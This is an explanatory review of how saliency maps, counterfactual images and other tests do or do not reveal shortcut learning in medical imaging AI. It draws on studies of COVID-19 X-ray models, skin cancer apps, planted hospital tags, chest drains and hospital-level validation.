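Explanation methods have helped researchers identify several real shortcuts, mostly in research models. They worked best when people used a heatmap or an altered image to form a hypothesis, then tested it by editing images and rerunning the model. They have been much less useful for detecting shortcuts that nobody suspects or for warning a clinician reading a single scan.

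### How a saliency map is made

A gradient-based saliency map shows how sensitive a model's score is to each pixel in an image. The software runs the image through the model, then works backwards through the network to calculate each pixel's gradient, using the same calculus used in training. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. If F(x) is the score for image x, the gradient at pixel *i* is ∂F/∂xᵢ. The software then colours each pixel according to the size of its gradient. A pixel in a colour photograph has three gradients, for red, green and blue, and *Explainable AI in Healthcare* notes that developers typically keep the largest.

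A plain gradient can miss an important cue. Suppose a metal token in the corner of an X-ray has brightness *t*, from 0 (absent) to 1, and the model's score is 2*t*, capped at 1. A real token has *t* = 1, so the score stays at 1 if the token gets slightly darker. The gradient is therefore zero and the token doesn't show up on the gradient map, even though removing it would cut the score from 1 to 0.

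Integrated Gradients solves this problem by comparing the image with a baseline, here the same X-ray without the token. It fades the baseline into the real image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in brightness. In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second half, so the average is 1. The brightness changes by 1, so the token gets a value of 1, which is its full effect on the score.

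Other methods produce similar heatmaps. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, so its maps show blurry regions rather than single pixels. SHAP hides patches of the image in many combinations and measures how the score changes.

A heatmap shows where the model is sensitive, but not what it responds to there. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques for Visualizing Deep Learning* points out that a basic gradient map doesn't show whether a pixel counts for or against the disease. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, add that heatmaps can miss a model's sensitivity to colour or scale and can't highlight something that is absent. For example, if a model gives an untreated pneumothorax a low score because there is no chest drain, the heatmap can't highlight the missing drain.

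### How a counterfactual image is made

A counterfactual image shows what would have to change for a classifier to give a different output. Researchers usually make one by training a second network, the generator, which takes a photograph and a target, such as "malignant", and draws an altered copy. The classifier then scores the copy. Training penalises the generator if the copy looks unrealistic, differs too much from the original, or gets a score that misses the target. Only the generator changes during training, so the edits it learns reflect the original classifier.

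The generator may also add artifacts, such as a slight blur. One remedy is to generate two copies of each photograph, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant, and compare the copies with each other. A blur that appears in both copies then can't be mistaken for a difference that affects the classification.

Some generators do not use the classifier at all. A CycleGAN learns to make images from one collection look as if they came from another, for instance to make healthy patients' X-rays look like those of patients with COVID-19. Its changes show how the two collections differ, but not whether a given classifier uses those differences.

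### COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained research models on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way to see what they would learn. None was an authorised device. The first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from an online repository, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 X-rays from NIH. The second, from Spain's Valencia region, had 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays and 96,270 others.

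The models did well on held-out images from their own dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on the other dataset. Models trained on the Valencia data also did badly elsewhere, even though their positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap remained when the team counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling probably didn't cause it.

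Saliency maps helped the researchers narrow down which shortcuts the classifiers might be using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where real signs of COVID-19 appear, but they often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows added to the images, and the image edges. The researchers also used a CycleGAN, an image-generating model, to turn negative X-rays into positive ones. It made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also altered the markers and borders. The classifiers usually changed their output for these altered images.

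DeGrave and colleagues then tested the suspected shortcuts by editing X-rays. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. To check whether any edit of that size would have the same effect, they swapped 1,000 random patches. The published p-values imply that only four of these swaps had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the estimated odds about 700-fold.

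The swaps are the strongest grade of evidence for a shortcut, although they were done on individual example images and don't show how many errors the markers caused. The explanations were useful for choosing what to swap, but the fall in accuracy on the second dataset had already shown that something was wrong.

The study also gives a reason to look for shortcuts even when accuracy doesn't fall. Separate networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both new and old hospitals. A COVID-19 model could use such cues and keep its accuracy, so DeGrave and colleagues argue that external testing alone isn't enough.

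### Skin cancer classifiers

A later audit by some of the same researchers started without any particular cue in mind. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues studied five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions. Two were consumer phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The third was a 2018 academic version of ModelDerm, whose developers later obtained European approval for a newer version. The other two were DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model, and a model built in the style of a competition winner. The researchers report no FDA authorisation for any of the five.

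The researchers trained two generators for each of the five classifiers, one for ordinary photographs and one for photographs taken through a dermatoscope. Two dermatologists looked at thousands of pairs of counterfactuals without knowing which image in each pair the classifier had labeled malignant. They recorded which one looked more like melanoma and described in their own words how the two differed.

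The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Darker lesions usually got more malignant scores, which agrees with medical practice. But hair, brown spots and texture in the surrounding skin also influenced some of the classifiers, as did a pink tint across the whole picture, which probably reflects the lighting or the camera. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in up to 42% of the pairs for the competition-style model.

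To check this result, the researchers digitally shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest change in any classifier's output was a fall of 0.17, which could change the classification of a borderline lesion but not a clear one.

The Scanoma finding is good evidence that an explanation method can lead researchers to a cue nobody had named in advance, and that the method works on a product. The pink tint may not be a shortcut in the strict sense, because that would require pinkness to have predicted melanoma in Scanoma's training data, and nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Moleanalyzer Pro's response to ink raises the same problem.

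Dermatologists can also report only what they notice and can describe. The generators sometimes change several things at once. In many pairs, the more malignant copy had darker surrounding skin, but DeGrave and colleagues couldn't tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to poor lighting. Either would be worrying, but a developer would fix them differently.

A saliency map probably would not have revealed most of these cues. Su-In Lee, who co-led the work, explains in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that the relevant features of skin overlap and differ in texture and tone. A dermatologist can't tell from a heatmap that highlights a lesion whether its colour, its pattern or the lighting mattered.

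### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Explanations of a real model are hard to judge because nobody knows for certain what the model relies on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used research models for X-rays of hands and knees. The hand task was to estimate the maturity of a child's bones, and they added a hospital tag to the X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. They also tried a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts.

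A model counted as faulty if adding the cue switched its output to the linked class in more than 85% of cases, and as sound if it did so in less than 10%. The table compares saliency maps for hand X-rays, with the tag as the cue. A score of 1 means two maps are identical, and the "ideal" map highlights only the tag.

| Saliency method | Faulty model's map and the ideal map | Sound model's map and the ideal map | Faulty and sound models' maps, on X-rays without a tag |
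|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. With plain gradients, the model that relied on the tag scored 0.65 and the one that didn't scored 0.56, a gap that a person looking at a single map could hardly notice. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut by itself, but it is a reason to run a test, such as the marker swap in the COVID-19 study.

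The last column covers a person who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person, but their scores are less clear. By their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so for three of the methods the faulty model's maps did look different from the sound model's. However, an auditor usually has no sound model to compare with.

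*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), written partly in response, supports this reading. It measures how much information an explanation contains about a model's dependence on a planted cue. The explanations often contained a substantial amount, but in a form that people often couldn't perceive.

The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag, and all the saliency methods did poorly on it even when the researchers knew what to look for. This is discouraging for medical imaging, because a scanner's effect on the look of an image is more like a blur than a tag, with no single location to highlight.

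Adebayo's team also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model that classified dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Among people who hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations made these people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only a concept-based method, which tests whether the output depends on a cue the user names in advance, brought the median down to 2. These results may not carry over to radiologists, since the task was classifying dog breeds.

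An auditor may be more likely to find a shortcut than this suggests if the cue is common. Suppose 20% of the diseased patients' X-rays carry a tag. An auditor who looks at maps for 20 of these X-rays, chosen at random, has a 99% chance of seeing at least one with a tag. If only 1% carry it, the chance falls to 18%, and the auditor would need to look at maps for about 300 X-rays to have a 95% chance. After seeing a tag, the auditor still has to recognise it as a problem and rule out a false alarm.

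The choice of explanation method also matters. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) compared six methods on research models that detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. As a shortcut cue, they added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted block that covered part of the image. The cue appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the diseased patients' X-rays, with the same proportion in training and testing. The AUC rose with the proportion and was almost 1 at 100%, so models would have scored higher on an ordinary accuracy test by using the shortcut.

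For images where adding the cue flipped the output, the team measured how many of the cue's pixels were among the top 10% on the map. SHAP and a model called Attri-Net did best. Unlike the other methods, which are add-ons, Attri-Net first draws a map for each disease and then bases its output on those maps. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but poor at finding the vertical lines. The gradient-based methods did poorly, and one of them, Guided Backpropagation, highlighted the cue about equally whether or not the model relied on it.

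Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour. This is compatible with Adebayo's result because the two teams set different tasks. Sun's team knew where the cue was and chose images in which it had changed the output. They left it to future work to test whether someone who didn't know where the cue was or which outputs it had changed would spot the problem.

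### Do saliency maps point to the right place?

Much of the criticism of saliency maps in radiology is about a different problem, that they often miss the disease. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two large public datasets. They checked whether each map found the abnormality, whether it changed when they scrambled the model's weights, and whether it stayed similar when they retrained the model or used a different design. Every method failed at least one check. The team recommends that developers who want to show where a finding is should train a model specifically to locate it. Other researchers applied the same criteria to arm X-rays, and again no method met all of them.

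Another team compared seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the most accurate, but all seven did worse than a radiologist, especially on small or irregular findings. Results on three-dimensional scans can be even worse. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from research models. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion.

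Missing the lesion isn't necessarily a fault in a map used to look for shortcuts, because a map can be what Lago and colleagues call faithful to the model without being plausible. The check with scrambled weights is more relevant. Scrambling destroys what the model has learned, so a map that looks the same afterwards can't have depended on it. In the test on arm X-rays, only three methods passed.

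If explanation maps often highlight the wrong part of the image for no good reason, an auditor will have many false leads to follow and may stop taking the maps seriously.

### Explanations for clinicians and for auditors

Explanations don't seem to protect clinicians much. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Each clinician saw the output of a normal model for some patients and of a deliberately biased model for others. One version of the biased model diagnosed pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see the outputs with or without heatmaps.

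Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points if it came with heatmaps. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. With heatmaps, the loss was 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The heatmaps could highlight parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis, and most clinicians still didn't discount the model's advice enough to avoid harm.

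Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called explainable AI a "false hope" in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, arguing that current methods can't reassure a doctor about a decision for an individual patient. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung, but the doctor has to guess what the model found there, and will tend to assume it was the sign a doctor would look for. They recommended thorough internal and external validation instead, and warned against making explanations a requirement for clinical use. Oakden-Rayner also led the chest-drain study, which found the problem without a heatmap.

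People who defend explanation methods mostly want to use them for auditing models, rather than for helping doctors with individual patients. According to Stanford HAI, the dermatology researchers want to give developers a chance to find and correct problems. An auditor can spend days looking at thousands of images and test each suspicion with an edited image, but a doctor with one patient can't do any of this. Ghassemi and colleagues accepted that explanation methods can describe in broad terms how a model works, so the two sides are mostly arguing about different uses.

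DeGrave's COVID-19 team called explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical deployment, while Ghassemi and colleagues wanted to rely on validation instead. The COVID-19 team has the stronger argument about external validation, which can miss a shortcut such as the chest drain. But explanations aren't the only solution, because subgroup analysis can expose a reliance on drains if the company already suspects it.

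Adebayo's experiments are a more serious challenge to the defenders, because they concern auditing itself. They suggest that a company could produce saliency maps for every image in its test set, find nothing alarming, and still have a model that relies on a shortcut. If regulators required only that the company submit maps, it could easily comply without learning whether its model relied on a shortcut. The dermatology audit was more convincing because the researchers used a richer method, had experts judge the images blind, and confirmed one of the main findings with an experiment.

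### Finding the chest drain without drain labels

Recent methods try to produce a written list of possible shortcuts. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried this on a research model for pneumothorax, not an authorised device. Their training set was an extreme case, with 576 X-rays showing both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 showing neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

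The researchers started from RAD-DINO, a foundation model for X-rays. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite RAD-DINO's output as 12,288 features, only 64 of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to something a person can recognise. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without, and had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, describe what each feature highlighted and rate from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a false cue.

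The researchers gave the language model no drain labels. In one version, they asked it to look for tubes and drains, and it scored 24 features at 8 or higher. In the other, they asked only for cues that were not evidence of a pneumothorax, and it scored 38 features at 8 or higher, including chest drains, heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image borders. The second version is closer to what an auditor needs because it doesn't tell the model which shortcut to look for.

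Fel and colleagues then used these features to train a classifier that depended less on the false cues. They divided patients into four groups by whether they had a pneumothorax and whether a drain was visible, and measured accuracy in the group where it was lowest. That accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on equal numbers from each group. Several versions of the new method matched or exceeded 56.0%.

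The experiment is promising but leaves several doubts:

- Drain labels were absent from the search for features but not from the whole experiment. To correct the classifier, the researchers used 600 X-rays that they had balanced by drain status, and they chose settings by accuracy in the worst group. A company without drain labels could do neither.
- The chest drain is a famous example, and a language model may well have read about it. A cue that no one has written about would be a harder test.
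- A high score shows that a feature looks like a false cue, not that the classifier relies on it. The 38 features are suspects, and an auditor would still have to test them.
- Each group in the test set had only 25 patients. An accuracy of 14 in 25, or 56%, has a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 73%.

Even the corrected classifiers would be too inaccurate to be of much use in a hospital. The list of suspected shortcuts is more valuable for premarket testing. A company could use an easily produced list of visible cues that go with the diagnosis to decide which subgroups to label and report.

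Counterfactual images can also reveal shortcuts. In the method of Bender and colleagues, a generator alters an image until the classifier's output changes, and a person or another model then judges whether the sign of disease has really changed. If the classifier labels an altered slide as healthy but the tumour is still there, the alteration has exposed a false cue. The judge needs to know what a tumour looks like but doesn't need a list of possible confounders. The researchers add such images to the training data with the correct label and retrain the model. One of their five datasets consists of lymph node slides from several hospitals, where the stain and scanner can act as shortcuts.

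The share of altered images that pass this judgement is also a useful measure. A model with a high share changes its output mostly when the disease changes. A low share is a warning even if the model's accuracy on ordinary test images is excellent.

### Evidence on authorised devices

Hardly any of this research involves devices that regulators have authorised. The two phone apps were on the market, but there is no sign that the FDA authorised them, and the version of ModelDerm in the audit was older than the one with European approval. In radiology, the closest test to a real product is in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, where Zhang, Chao and colleagues made small changes to chest X-rays and ran them through a commercial prototype. The prototype's AUC fell by 8.6%, but its saliency maps did not change. When experts tried to pick out the altered images, less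 than 44.8% of their answers were correct. The maps would have given a radiologist no warning that the prototype had become less accurate. But the researchers designed the changes to expose this weakness, so the result doesn't show how the maps would behave with a real shortcut.

Lack of access is one reason for the gap. Gradient methods and counterfactual generators usually require the model itself, and the developers of several other dermatology systems declined to share theirs with DeGrave and colleagues. SHAP needs only the model's scores, but most triage devices don't show them. Manufacturers have the model, the scores and the training data, so they could run every method described here before applying to the FDA.

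## Which other tests can find a shortcut before deployment?

A manufacturer can measure a model's reliance on a cue directly by matching test patients, covering or editing part of the image, or retraining the model. Hospitals can run the simpler tests, which need only the device's output on a chosen set of images. Some of these tests work only if someone already suspects a particular cue.

| Test | What it needs | Who could run it |
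|---|---|---|
| Matching patients on a confounder | A record of the confounder for every patient | Manufacturer or hospital |
| Covering the diseased area | The position of that area in each image | Manufacturer, or a hospital whose device accepts edited images |
| Adding or removing a cue | Realistic edits or repeat images | Manufacturer, or a hospital whose device accepts edited images |
| Results for each hospital | Enough patients at every hospital | Manufacturer, or several hospitals together |
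| Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute | The training data and many retrained copies of the model | Manufacturer |
| Training on shuffled pixels | The training data and one extra model | Manufacturer |
| A local set of difficult cases | A few hundred labelled images | Hospital |

The FDA wouldn't have to run any of these tests itself, because its reviewers can ask a company for additional information.

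### Matching patients

Matching goes further than subgroup analysis. The tester pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one who has the same value of a suspected confounder. When Badgeley and colleagues did this, they found that their hip fracture model could barely detect fractures.

Matching uses up data quickly. In the imaginary test of a pneumothorax model on 1,000 X-rays, only 25 healthy patients had a chest drain, so matching on drains leaves 125 pairs. The model's sensitivity falls from 92% in the full test to 68% in those pairs, and its specificity falls from 90% to 76%. These drops make the shortcut obvious, but three quarters of the X-rays went unused. Matching on the ward and the scanner as well might leave too few pairs to reveal a shortcut.

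Careless matching can also produce a false alarm. If the tester matches pneumonia patients with equally breathless patients who don't have pneumonia, many of the latter will have heart failure or another lung disease, which makes their X-rays harder to tell from pneumonia. The AUC may then fall even if the model has no shortcut. Badgeley's team matched in stages, adding the hospital factors last, which made it easier to see how much each group of factors contributed.

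A hospital may be better placed than the manufacturer to run this test, because it has ward and treatment information that image files often lack. If the device shows only alerts, the hospital can still compare sensitivity and specificity, but not the AUC. Neither the hospital nor the manufacturer can match on a factor that nobody recorded.

### Covering the disease

The tester covers the part of the image where the disease would appear, such as the lungs, and runs the model again. If the model can still separate patients with pneumonia from those without it, it must be using something else in the picture. The tester doesn't have to guess beforehand what that something is. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) suggests this test as one way to look for shortcuts in a pneumonia model, although the paper's experiments used a different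 method.

A high AUC on images with the lungs covered is more informative than a low one. The AUC could drop because the model wasn't trained on X-rays with a black box in the middle, or because the box also hides the shortcut. For example, a chest drain runs into the chest, so covering the lungs would hide most of it, and a model that relied on drains would appear to pass.

A model can also get a high AUC on blacked-out images without relying on a shortcut. If the tester traces the outline of each patient's lungs, the shape of the black area may show that a lung has collapsed or that the heart is enlarged. Using the same rectangle on every image avoids this. Some diseases also leave signs outside the blacked-out area, such as swelling in the soft tissue near a broken bone.

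Some developers might prefer to train a new model on the covered images. That would show whether the data contain a usable shortcut, but not whether the product on sale uses it.

### Adding or removing a cue

Editing the cue gives the strongest grade of evidence, as the experiment with surgical ink on moles showed. The test can be small because it compares each image with an edited copy of itself. For example, a tester might add a chest drain to 100 X-rays of healthy lungs and find that the device's output changes on ten of them, always from "no pneumothorax" to "pneumothorax". If the edit had no consistent effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of all ten going the same way would be 1 in 512.

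The tester also needs a control edit, because a device might react to any foreign object pasted onto an image. DeGrave's COVID-19 team swapped random patches between images for this reason. A drain is fairly easy to draw, but a scanner affects the look of the whole image, which is much harder to imitate. Scanning each patient on two different scanners would solve that problem but expose patients to extra radiation.

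Testers can use simulated images to avoid exposing patients to radiation. The FDA's catalogue of optional regulatory science tools includes VICTRE, software that simulates breasts and their mammograms. A tester can image the same simulated breast under different settings and see whether the device's output changes. However, simulated images may lack the faint traces a real scanner leaves, so this test could miss a shortcut that relies on them.

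A hospital could run an editing test if its device accepted altered files, though it would probably need the vendor to set up a separate test installation. Whoever runs the test learns only about the cue they edited.

### Results for each hospital

Reporting results separately for each site is easy for a manufacturer, which knows where its test images came from. It would have revealed the shortcut in the pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on pooled hospital data, but it can't reveal a cue that works equally well within every hospital.

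The main requirement for a test is enough patients. *The Challenge Dataset*, a December 2022 preprint by Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, calculates how many are needed. If a device truly catches 95% of diseased patients, a test needs 37 diseased patients to have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is above 80%. For the same chance, it needs 68 to show that sensitivity is above 85%, and 203 to show that it is above 90%.

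In the FDA's public summaries, 300 patients and four hospitals are both typical numbers for a test. Together they give 75 patients per hospital. If half of them have the disease, each hospital only just reaches 37 patients with the disease.

Manufacturers could reasonably object that, with small samples, a device will appear to do worse at some hospitals by chance. If a device had a sensitivity of 90% everywhere and six hospitals each tested it on 37 diseased patients, the lowest of the six results would typically be about 84%. A reviewer who asked the company to explain every low result would often be asking about chance variation.

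### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Age is a difficult cue to judge because many diseases become more common with age, so a model's use of it may be justified. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts the use of age as a shortcut only if it makes accuracy less equal between age groups without considerably improving overall accuracy.

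They worked with research models, not authorised devices. Most of the models looked for fluid around the lungs (an effusion) on the NIH chest X-rays. The test has five steps:

1. Give the model a second output, which predicts the patient's age from the same internal features as the diagnosis.
2. Train many copies. In some, training strengthens the features that predict age, and in others it weakens them.
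3. Freeze each copy's features and train a probe on them to measure how well they still predict age.
4. Measure how each copy's sensitivity and false alarm rate change with the patient's age.
5. Check whether the copies that encode age more strongly also have larger differences between ages.

Brown and colleagues retrained 125 copies of a model, five at each of 25 settings. An ordinary model's features predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a model trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The retrained copies' errors covered most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6 years.

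To check the method, the researchers also removed some training images to make the link between age and effusion stronger or weaker. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the error in predicting age and the accuracy gap. A negative correlation means that copies that encoded less about age were fairer, which is the sign of a shortcut.

| Training data | Difference in average age, effusion or not | Mean AUC | Correlation |
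|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Stronger link | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.883 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |

The models with the strongest shortcut had the highest AUC, so a buyer who compared only the AUCs would have picked them.

The experiment also confirms that a probe alone can't identify a shortcut. Brown and colleagues compared copies whose features predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the odds of a flag differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in copies trained on balanced data and 47% in those trained on the data with the stronger link.

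The test pointed to a shortcut in one of two further experiments but not in the other. A model for detecting enlarged hearts performed less equally for Black and White patients when it encoded race more strongly, and some of the retrained copies were fairer without being less accurate. A skin model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. However, changing how strongly the model encoded age had no consistent effect on the gap in sensitivity. The cause may have been something else, such as too few examples of acne in older people, in which case a company that assumed a shortcut would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

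However, the correlation for acne was −0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut on the original chest X-rays. The p-value also depends on how many copies the researchers train. With 200 usable copies, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.01. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the test detects a shortcut but doesn't measure its strength or impact, so a regulator couldn't use the result alone to decide whether a device is safe.

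Only a manufacturer could run this test, because it requires the training data and a record of the attribute for each patient. Training 125 copies may be practical for a small X-ray model but require a lot of computing for a large one. The test also evaluates the training method more than the finished product, which is only one of many models that the same data and design could produce.

### Estimating accuracy at new hospitals without their data

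Ong Ly and colleagues don't need anyone to name a cue. They randomly shuffle the pixels within each training image, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the number of dark and bright pixels. Then they train the same kind of model on the shuffled images. A radiologist could diagnose nothing from them, so a model that beats guessing must be using the overall mix of brightness. The researchers argue that this mix mostly reflects the scanner and its settings, and they subtract its contribution:

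estimated AUC at a new hospital = normal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

If brightness reveals nothing about the diagnosis, the shuffled AUC is 0.5 and the estimate equals the normal AUC.

The study covered 13 datasets from 207,487 patients and included heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge notes as well as images. All the models were research models. The table shows some of the results, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

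| Training data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | AUC on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 (Stanford), 0.76 (NIH) |
| Stanford chest X-rays | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 (Boston), 0.76 (NIH) |
| Boston and NIH X-rays pooled | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 (Stanford) |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, for lung scarring | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
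| Heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Average of all datasets | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the internal AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. Pooling data from two hospitals didn't remove the problem. The researchers also ran the shuffled models on shuffled data from the outside source, where their average AUC was 0.52. The brightness cues were almost useless on that data, which is good evidence that they came from local equipment and practice rather than the diseases.

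Some of the estimates behind the average were poor. The estimate for heart tracings was 0.18 too low, and for the Stanford X-rays, the ordinary internal AUC predicted the results at the other two sites better than the corrected AUC did. The subtraction assumes that the normal model gains as much from brightness as the shuffled model can, and that none of this gain carries over to another hospital. But a model that can learn from the whole image may rely on brightness much less.

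The method also misses cues that leave the mix of brightness unchanged. If one hospital puts its metal marker in the left corner and another puts it in the right, the marker's position identifies the hospital, but the shuffled images contain the same pixels either way. Ong Ly and colleagues say the method can detect rulers and monitor leads. A chest drain changes relatively few pixels, so it might be harder to detect. Some diseases also change the mix of brightness, and the method would wrongly treat that change as a shortcut.

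This test requires much less training than Brown's because a manufacturer needs to train only one extra model. The researchers say it could help regulators measure how acquisition and site factors affect a model, which the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts ask developers to consider. They still recommend testing at independent hospitals. Because the test's estimate can be wrong by 0.18, it is more useful as a warning than as a substitute for outside data.

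### One hospital's test on 410 X-rays

Hospitals can test a product on their own patients before switching it on. Sanayei and colleagues did this at Trillium Health Partners, a community health system in Ontario, with an outside developer's triage software, which flags chest X-rays with any abnormality. The preprint doesn't name the developer or give the software's regulatory status, so readers can't treat its results as evidence about an authorised device.

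The team chose 250 recent X-rays and added 160 that they expected to be difficult or risky. They call the collection a Challenge Dataset.

| X-rays | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figures | – | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| Recent, unselected | 250 | 75.2% | 82.9% |
| Poor image quality | 40 | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% | – |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50.0% | – |
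| Only one finding | 20 | 50.0% | – |
| Pneumothorax with a chest drain | 20 | 60.0% | – |
| Pneumothorax without a drain | 20 | 60.0% | – |

On the unselected X-rays, sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points below the developer's figure and specificity was 10.5 points below. Chance can't explain the drop in sensitivity, since the upper end of its confidence interval is only 82.4%. A radiologist reviewed individual errors. The software and three research models that the team ran for comparison all missed an obvious case of air in the middle of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency. But the software caught a very small pneumothorax that two of the research models missed.

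The chest drain comparison directly checks for the best-known shortcut in the field. The software found 12 of 20 pneumothorax cases with a drain and 12 of 20 without. This is only mildly reassuring, because with groups this small the true detection rates could differ by about 30 percentage points in either direction. The team also didn't collect X-rays of patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, so the test couldn't show whether drains cause false alarms.

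The preprint reports how much work the test takes but not how much money it costs. The 410 images are about 1% of the 40,000 X-rays the hospitals take each year. If radiologists had set aside suitable cases during their normal work, they would have collected more than 80% of the images in six months and 96% in a year. A radiologist also had to confirm the labels. Sanayei and colleagues accept that this may be too much work for some hospitals, and that a small local test can't replace a large external one.

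A local test can guide practical decisions that a premarket test can't. If a hospital found that drains caused the software to make errors, it could switch the software off in intensive care, where drains are common, and keep using it elsewhere.

### Who chooses which cues to test?

Matching, editing and Brown's method all require testers to name the cue they suspect. Covering the disease, shuffling the pixels and comparing hospitals can show that something is wrong without a named cue, but they don't identify the cause.

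Methods for correcting shortcuts can also require information about which images contain the cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods on research models, including one for lymph node slides from two hospitals. Four of the five needed this information. Delzer and Bender tried to get it automatically with SpRAy, a program that makes a heatmap for each image and groups similar heatmaps, so that a person can look at a few groups instead of every image. SpRAy worked poorly when cues were complex or when very few images broke the link between cue and diagnosis. Müller and Berens also gave their correction methods a confounder label for every training image.

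Explanation-based methods generally worked better than the others in Delzer and Bender's comparison. The counterfactual method of Bender and colleagues, which doesn't need cue labels, was the most consistent. Bender helped to develop it, so an independent comparison would be useful. Scarce data also made corrections hard to check. The rarest groups, such as tumours from the hospital that supplied mostly healthy tissue, had eight images for training and two for validation. With two images, a model's accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a developer can hardly tell which corrected model is best.

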